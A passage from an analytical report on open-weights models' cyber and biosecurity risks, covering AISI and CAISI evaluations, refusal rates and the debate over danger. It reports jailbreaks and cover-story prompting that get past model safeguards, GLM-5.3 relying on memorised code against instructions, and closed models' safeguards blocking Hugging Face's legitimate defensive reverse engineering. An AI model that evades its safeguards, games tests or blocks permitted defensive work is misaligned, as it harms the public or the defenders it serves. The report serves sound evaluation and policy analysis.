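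AISI concluded that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind, while those released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. The 4 to 7 month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose result on The Last Ones implies a lag of more than seven months.

Open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run cost as much as 71 DeepSeek runs, though repeated runs don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. On narrow tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

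AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its prompts or tools to them. It gives less weight to the results from the cyber ranges because it has few of them and because a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The narrow tasks include only eight at expert level, so each one changes the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

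A lag in months can sound smaller than the difference in ability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that pace, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that closed models can handle tasks between

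2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

times as long. The true figure for mid-2026 was probably higher, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed, had far exceeded that trend in the spring. AISI cautions that its study cannot predict whether open models will make the same jump.

### Refusals and how the request is worded

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. The model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which have the same technical content as an attack but no stated bad intent.

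This helps explain why SaferAI found that the same model refused none of its hacking tasks. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

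The leading closed models refuse far more often, so CAISI switched off the companies' separate filters before measuring what those models could do.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in The Last Ones in one of ten runs. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

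One success in ten tries is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even at a 10% rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent tries, provided the failures went unnoticed.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so small differences on this test mean little. Kimi K3 never reached the final milestone, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

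The security company Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as the first open model the company had seen complete one of its multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had completed any of these scenarios. Kimi K3 completed none of Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended searches for flaws in real systems. Irregular thinks the remaining gap with closed models has less to do with basic security knowledge than with staying reliable over a long operation.

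Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to Z.ai's figures in My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

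In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of nearly five points on either side, so the test can't show which model is better. In April, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated cases. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in these conclusions, but CAISI independently called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model so far.

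GLM-5.3 looks further behind on other measures. It completed 3 of 13 of Irregular's scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Contamination also affected some results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs that Irregular examined, although Irregular had told the model not to rely on memory. Memorised code could still help an attacker, but it would be little use against a company's private software.

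### Whether general scores predict hacking ability

GLM-5.2 offers a fairly direct check, because the two institutes measured it in several ways within a few weeks.

| Measure | Closed model at about the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber ability | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
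| AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The overall six-month lag was a decent predictor of the cyber lags. GLM-5.2 was somewhat better at short hacking tasks than its overall ability suggested. On a long attack, it did about as well as expected or slightly worse.

A single reasoning benchmark does much worse. The next table gives CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and three closed models. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles.

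| Model | GPQA Diamond | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 39.3% | 21.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 70.5% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 appears to have no lag on GPQA Diamond, where it is level with Opus 4.8 and within the margin of error of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview scores more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. The GPQA scores are close partly because the benchmark is nearly saturated, and they don't show the differences in the other columns.

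Hacking ability also consists of several skills. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the puzzles, given the margins of error, but were more than 16 points apart at writing exploits. CAISI combines its cyber tests into one number, much as Epoch AI does with general benchmarks, and one number can't show that two models tie on one kind of task and differ widely on another.

General scores mislead most when a developer has trained a model for hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 level on a general index, but Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never wrote a complete exploit. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, according to its developer, and wrote complete exploits in about an eighth of attempts when Anthropic tested it. A model can also be weaker at hacking than its general scores suggest. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek V3.1 trailed American models by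 more in software engineering and cyber tasks than in other subjects.

Hacking is easy to test and also unusually easy to train, because a program can check automatically whether an attack worked. A developer can let a model practise thousands of times and reinforce whatever succeeded, which would be far too slow in a laboratory. OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss in hacking barely raised its scores, but Z.ai's much larger effort more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score. A GPT-4-level score on general tests is therefore less reassuring about cyber attack than about biology if somebody has since trained the model in hacking.

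### Open models in defence

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. They have to work out what malicious code does and find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test that had gone wrong. Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus, but their safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open models instead. One was GLM-5.2, which had done worse in the safety tests because it would perform such tasks.

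That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open models. They acknowledged the risks, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. AISI, which warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", also notes that organisations can adapt open models and run them privately, without sending data to the developer. This privacy matters to a company investigating a breach, because its records may contain passwords and customers' details.

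The Hugging Face case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defenders at a bad moment, but weaker evidence that everyone should have the models' weights. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anthropic believed attackers did not yet have anything comparable. A similar scheme might have helped Hugging Face if it had been enrolled before the attack, but many small organisations would probably never be enrolled. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

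Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than many of their targets. In his example, reported by The Next Web, a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

Z.ai says it worked with Chinese security teams and used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When it announced the model, 53 of the flaws were public, and thousands remained confidential while Z.ai notified the projects. Maintainers then have to write each patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. An attacker with the same model needs only one flaw that a target hasn't fixed. Delangue's argument is strongest for large technology companies, which can patch their own systems quickly, and much weaker for hospitals, which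 depend on suppliers and can't easily take equipment out of service.

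## The arguments for and against calling these models dangerous

Most published arguments about the danger of GPT-4-class open-weights models concern biological attacks. Nobody can test this risk directly, so both sides rely on indirect evidence. Each side's reasoning can be stated as four premises and a conclusion.

### The argument that they are not dangerous

1. Controlled trials of models at GPT-4's level found no clear uplift.
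2. The obstacles that remain for an attacker are physical, and a language model can't remove them.
3. Anyone has been able to download such models since 2024, and no known catastrophe has followed.
4. Much stronger open models are now available, so nothing depends on these ones any more.
5. So GPT-4-class open models are not dangerous.

Few people defend every step. The point about the lack of a catastrophe comes up mostly in informal debate. The points about trials and physical obstacles have official support in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden had ordered the previous October. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond,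 rather than restricting or promoting open weights.

NTIA's advice against restrictions was not really a verdict on GPT-4-class open models. NTIA began collecting comments in February and published its report a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, so the report can hardly have drawn on independent tests of that model. In a fact sheet published with the report, NTIA (2024) limited its advice to "currently available systems", and it acknowledges in the report that its findings give little insight into future releases.

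The most detailed attack on the evidence for danger is *Propaganda or Science*, an essay published in November 2023 by a writer who goes by 1a3orn. It examines a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn checked the paper's citations on biological risk against two standards, which the essay calls the Principle of Substitution and the Blocker Principle. The first requires evidence that models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere. The second requires evidence that a lack of information is what stops people from making weapons.

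1a3orn found no good evidence on either point. Anthropic reported that experts spent more than 150 hours probing its models, and that an unrestricted model could speed up an attacker somewhat compared with the internet alone. But it published no data and did not say whether the experts also spent 150 hours with a search engine. Other citations led back to the MIT class exercise, which had no control group. 1a3orn also noted that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded much of this work, and suspected that the research served a policy goal. The funding is a reason to look closely at the studies, but the missing control groups would be a flaw whoever funded them.

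The essay was largely right about the evidence of 2023. But as commenters pointed out, the policy paper says in a footnote that it does not claim existing models are too risky. The paper was about future models, some of which now exist. Poor evidence of danger also doesn't show that the models are safe, and 1a3orn accepted that Anthropic's statements were "more than zero evidence" about future models.

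### What "no clear uplift" covers

NTIA wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" compared with the internet on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The trials don't support a claim that strong, because they were too small, or reported in too little detail, to rule out a moderate effect.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concludes that, on the available evidence, public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with internet access alone. It also quotes a US commission on biotechnology, which said in January 2024 that the models provided no information that wasn't already online.

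Critics pointed out that Gopal and colleagues' exercise with Llama 2 had no control group. Gopal and colleagues replied that a model could help people without providing anything new, by finding the right page faster or explaining it better. 1a3orn answered by imagining that Google's search method had arrived only in 2020. Researchers could then have made the same complaint about search engines, which also make scattered information easy to find, but few people would think it a good enough reason to ban them.

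The comparison with search engines shows that convenience alone doesn't prove a model is dangerous. Convenience may still do harm, since search engines may well have helped some attackers, and people accept that risk because of the benefits. Trials are needed to measure how much convenience a model adds, and those of models at GPT-4's level don't rule out a modest effect on planning. They rule out less for people with laboratory training, whom nobody has tested doing laboratory work.

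### Whether the remaining obstacles are physical

NTIA points out that an attacker has to produce a pathogen or chemical in the real world, which takes expertise and equipment, and that information about design may not be the highest barrier. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* traces laboratory skill to hands-on mentoring, which builds the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures need. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that a weapons programme has to join many stages of work into one process and keep the people and equipment working together, an obstacle that tests of single tasks miss. The article recommends that governments focus on disrupting this integration and the acquisition of expertise, rather than start by regulating new technology.

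1a3orn argues that if other obstacles make up 99.9% of the difficulty of making a weapon and missing knowledge makes up 0.1%, a language model can remove only the 0.1%. This is right if "difficulty" means time or money, because saving one day on a 1,000-day project changes very little.

Adding up the steps' difficulties doesn't work if "difficulty" means the chance of failing, because the chances of success at each step multiply. In the invented five-step project, the novice had a 2% chance of success at the physical step and about a 6% chance of getting all four information steps right. Perfect information would raise the overall chance of success from 0.125% to 2%, a factor of 16, even though the physical step is by far the hardest.

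1a3orn's example of a physical obstacle is the need for refined uranium to build an atomic bomb. Governments guard the uranium rather than censoring physics textbooks. Biology may not have an equally effective point of control. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help people weaponise pandemic-level viruses quickly with "widely available materials". If he is right, controlling materials would help much less than it does with nuclear weapons, although companies that make DNA to order can still screen orders.

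The Massachusetts laboratory trial supports the premise that novices face real physical obstacles. Someone who already works in a laboratory has overcome many of them, so the premise does little to show that a model would not help that person.

### More than two years without a catastrophe

People have been able to download Llama 3.1 405B for about 2.2 years, and nobody has publicly linked a mass-casualty attack to it or to any other open model. How much this shows depends on how often such a catastrophe would be expected if the models were dangerous. If they caused r extra catastrophes a year on average, the chance of seeing none in t years would be

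e^(−rt)

The last column of the table is for someone who began by giving a 50% chance to the rate in that row and a 50% chance to open models having no effect.

| Extra catastrophes | Chance of none in 2.2 years | Belief in that rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 11% | 10% |
| One every 10 years | 80% | 45% |
| One every 100 years | 98% | 49% |

The record is good evidence against a rate of one catastrophe a year, but almost no evidence against a rate of one a century. Ruling out the lower rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Even a risk that rare could matter a great deal: if each catastrophe killed 10 million people, the average toll would be 100,000 deaths a year.

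A record of failed attempts would be more informative than a record of catastrophes. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred succeeds. One catastrophe a century would then mean about one attempt a year. If the police caught and announced half of those attempts, we would have about a one in three chance of hearing of none in 2.2 years. Hearing of none would therefore lower a 50% belief in a rate of one catastrophe a century to 25%, while seeing no catastrophes over the same period would lower it only to 49%.

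But nobody has a complete record of attempts to misuse these models. Police and intelligence services don't announce every case, and developers can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Making a biological weapon could also take years, so someone who started with Llama in 2024 might not have finished.

Cyber attacks are much more common, so two years of them should provide more evidence. NTIA's report already mentions that Meta's Llama 2 may have helped attackers obtain other people's login details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks that people carried out with Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals breached a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Suspected Russian spies had Claude rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic adds that anyone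 can download programs that provide much of what is needed to run such attacks automatically.

These attackers used closed models far newer than GPT-4, so their success is not evidence about Llama 3.1 405B. But it does show that "no catastrophe" is a poor summary of the record on cyberattacks, because criminals now use language models to help commit serious crimes short of catastrophe. Nobody knows what share of those crimes involves older open models.

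### Whether anything still depends on these models

The claim that stronger models have made GPT-4-class ones irrelevant is the best supported of the four. It follows from the concept of marginal risk, which NTIA also used. NTIA's report counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology, and greater than the risk from models whose weights were already public. Another GPT-4-class release would clearly not meet the last condition now.

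*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) extends the argument to restrictions. It argues that people who lose access to open models without getting a supervised alternative will turn to informal copies or to providers in other countries, where nobody monitors their use. Its evidence is mostly about related problems, including a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted computer chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get round restrictions, but not that dangerous use increases overall, because some people give up when access becomes harder.

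A bigger problem is that this premise doesn't support the conclusion. Stronger models make it pointless to restrict Llama 3.1 405B, but their existence doesn't show whether it could help someone do serious harm. Similarly, if a town already has a hundred unlocked gun cabinets, one more adds little danger, but it still isn't safe. NTIA also warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

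### The argument that they are dangerous

1. The models give guidance that a search engine does not.
2. Their safeguards come off, and nobody can recall the copies.
3. So many people can use them that even a small chance of success adds up.
4. The harm could be vast, so even a small rise in its probability matters.
5. So GPT-4-class open models are dangerous.

People on both sides, including NTIA, accept that users can strip an open model's safeguards and that nobody can feasibly reverse a release. The disputed claim is that these models give people guidance they didn't already have. The rest of the argument for calling them dangerous depends on this claim, because removing a model's safeguards and multiplying its users makes no difference if it gives them nothing new.

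### Brent and McKelvey's test

The main support for the claim about guidance comes from Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, who argue that tacit knowledge is not an obstacle, starting with the example of Breivik's bomb. They released a first version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, in June 2025, and RAND published the final version, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, on 31 December 2025.

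Brent and McKelvey's evidence from models comes from conversations with Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked the models how to recover live poliovirus from DNA that a company had made to order, a test case that they say applies to other viruses. They report that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance, and conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they also say that a user can get such help by giving the model a plausible cover story about legitimate research.

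This test is directly relevant to GPT-4-class open models, because Llama 3.1 405B is one and the other two models were at a similar level. It shows that such a model can produce accurate text about a difficult procedure, but it had no control group, so it doesn't show uplift.

Brent and McKelvey's method counts how many points of a procedure a conversation with a model covers, but not how many the same person could find with a search engine in the same time. Suppose a procedure has 20 points that a user must get right, and the conversation covers 18. The model added one point if the person could have found 17 by searching, but 12 if they would have found only 6.

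Brent and McKelvey point to earlier efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens as evidence that text can convey laboratory know-how. If those documents do convey it, someone who has them needs the model less, which makes the missing number more important.

The results also depend on who asks the questions. Brent and McKelvey held the conversations themselves, and people who already know what a good answer looks like can correct a model when it goes wrong. A novice might accept a wrong answer or never ask about an essential step. Meta's trial of the same Llama model had a control group and participants with little training, and it found no significant uplift in their plans. The two results are compatible, because a model can give accurate guidance and still add little to what a group with a search engine produces in six hours.

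Brent and McKelvey make a stronger case when they criticise other people's safety tests. They argue that benchmarks overlook the help models give to both skilled people and non-experts, and the shortage of trials with trained people supports them. A fairer version of their own test would be cheap to run. Someone else could hold the conversations, another group could answer the same questions using a search engine and the published papers, and graders could mark both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

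### Safeguards and copies

CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for models altered to stop refusing requests, so users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves.

One objection is that retraining can remove the safeguards of closed models too. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own retraining service for less than 20 cents. But a company that runs such a service can screen the examples people submit and close the accounts of those who misuse it, as NTIA points out. Nobody can do either once a model's weights are released. The difference between open and closed models is smaller if the company doesn't use these controls.

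The danger added by losing safeguards depends on how much harm they were preventing, so it is small for a model that gives attackers little help. But if developers misjudge how much help the model gives, they cannot undo the mistake.

### Many users

Suppose 10 million people can use a model and one in a million of them seriously attempts an attack, for a total of ten attempts. With the invented project's figures, each attempt has a 0.125% chance of success with a search engine and a 1.3% chance with the model. The chance of at least one success rises from 1.2% to about 12%. That is a large increase, but it depends on how many people attempt an attack, so download figures are the wrong measure of danger.

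The number of potential attackers is very uncertain. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the typical American mass shooter is a man acting alone without special expertise or resources. If models mainly help people like him, they add many more potential attackers than if they mainly help people with training, though each trained attacker is more likely to succeed.

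The attempts may not be independent either. If a model gives all ten attackers the same wrong advice about one step, all ten fail. In the extreme case, where they either all succeed or all fail, the chance that any succeed is only 1.3%. The average number of successes is still about 0.13, because all ten succeed when the advice works.

### A small rise in the chance of a vast harm

If a model added one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, it would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. No trial could detect a change that small. On this view, a statistically significant result is far too much evidence to require before worrying.

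But almost any useful technology, including textbooks and university courses, might raise the chance by one in 10,000. Someone who makes this argument needs a reason to think that a model raises the risk by more than those do. For GPT-4-class models, Brent and McKelvey's test doesn't provide that reason, because of the missing comparison.

1a3orn also objects that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The essay argues that the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, so if open models sped up cures for several kinds of cancer, even a hundred such attacks could be worth it. One commenter replied that anthrax is the wrong comparison, because biosecurity experts worry about pandemics that could kill far more people. The commenter also thought that models good enough to help cure cancer would probably be good enough to help make weapons. This second point seems right, and it implies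 that a GPT-4-class model too weak to contribute much to an attack is probably too weak to contribute much to a cure, so its main benefits lie outside biology.

In the post for Anthropic, Amodei argues that a capable model might help people make weapons quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years, even in an emergency programme like the American one for COVID-19. He is writing about "sufficiently capable" models, though, and does not claim that any model at GPT-4's level could provide this help.

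### Official and company positions in 2026

Official assessments reported greater concern by 2026, but about newer models. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) called the real-world effect of AI on weapons development unclear, partly because governments keep key evidence secret and some of the tests that would settle the question are illegal. It added that rapid progress on benchmarks made large-scale risks from "near-future models" increasingly hard to rule out.

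The next edition, published in February 2026, was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That result reflects the limits of the tests as well as the abilities of the models. It justifies caution with a new release, but it doesn't show that the models help novices, and it concerns models much more capable than GPT-4.

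Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They don't recommend which mistake to risk.

In the summer of 2026, the argument in the United States was about the strongest open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 prompted the companies' letter defending open weights, and that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

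Amodei replied in his post of 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable ones entirely. He doesn't say what the capability threshold should be, but one set in 2026 seems very unlikely to cover a new model at GPT-4's level.

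Anthropic sells access to closed models, so rules that burden open ones could help its business. Amodei denies that this is his aim. Testing open and closed models under the same rules would be a fair way to find out which are dangerous, but it would come too late for models already released.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude for biological work that could support weapons development. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic's five case studies all involved researchers doing advanced work with both peaceful and harmful uses. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the users got around regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives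 a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Anthropic banned the accounts.

The cases show that trained people seek this kind of help and will make an effort to get it. They don't show how much Claude helped, or that any of the researchers intended to make a weapon. The researchers could have downloaded open models much stronger than GPT-4 and used them in private, but they chose a monitored service. That is weak evidence that they found Claude more useful, though it may just have been more convenient.

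Anthropic could see these cases partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on, as CBS News points out. If the same researchers had run Llama 3.1 405B on their own computers, no company would have had accounts to ban or anything to disclose. The lack of known biological misuse of open models therefore doesn't show whether such misuse is rare or fairly common.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement would survive even if everyone accepted the same facts. One reason is that the sides put the burden of proof in different places. 1a3orn wants evidence of harm before anyone bans open models. Companies that added safeguards in 2025 acted because they lacked evidence of safety. Suppose p is the chance that a model is dangerous, H is the cost of releasing a dangerous one, and B is the cost of withholding a harmless one. Withholding is the better choice when

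pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + H)

If releasing a dangerous model and withholding a safe one are equally harmful, a developer should withhold a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as harmful, a 1% chance of danger is enough to withhold it. Two people who both think the chance is 5% can therefore disagree about release because they weigh the two mistakes differently, and more trials won't necessarily resolve the disagreement.

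Before a release, there is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer, because a company can release a withheld model later but can't recall a published one. NTIA adds that evidence of a risk might arrive only after the model that causes it. It suggests watching the leading closed models for early warnings, since open models are likely to reach similar abilities within months or years. GPT-4-class open-weights models have already been released, so this reasoning no longer applies to them, and anyone who now proposes a restriction has to show that it would achieve something.

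The sides also have different users in mind. The argument from physical obstacles is about novices, and the evidence for it is fairly good. The most worrying cases in Anthropic's disclosure involve researchers, for whom the argument is weak. Both sides could be right, because GPT-4-class models might save a trained virologist some months of work even if they can't turn an amateur into a bioterrorist.

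"Dangerous" can also be an absolute judgement about what a model can do, or a marginal one about what it adds to the tools people already have. Brent and McKelvey make an absolute judgement when they write that models can already guide motivated users. NTIA makes a marginal one, asking what open weights add to other models and technologies. Another model like Llama 3.1 405B adds almost nothing in 2026 by NTIA's standard, although Llama is still at least as dangerous by Brent and McKelvey's standard as it was on the day of its release.

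The hardest disagreement is over rare catastrophes. Some people multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm and take the result seriously, while others distrust the result when the probability is a guess, because it depends almost entirely on that guess. The hypothetical pandemic would add an average of 1,000 deaths a year if the models raised its yearly probability by one in 10,000, but only one death a year if they raised it by one in 10 million. No published evidence on GPT-4-class models can distinguish between those two estimates.
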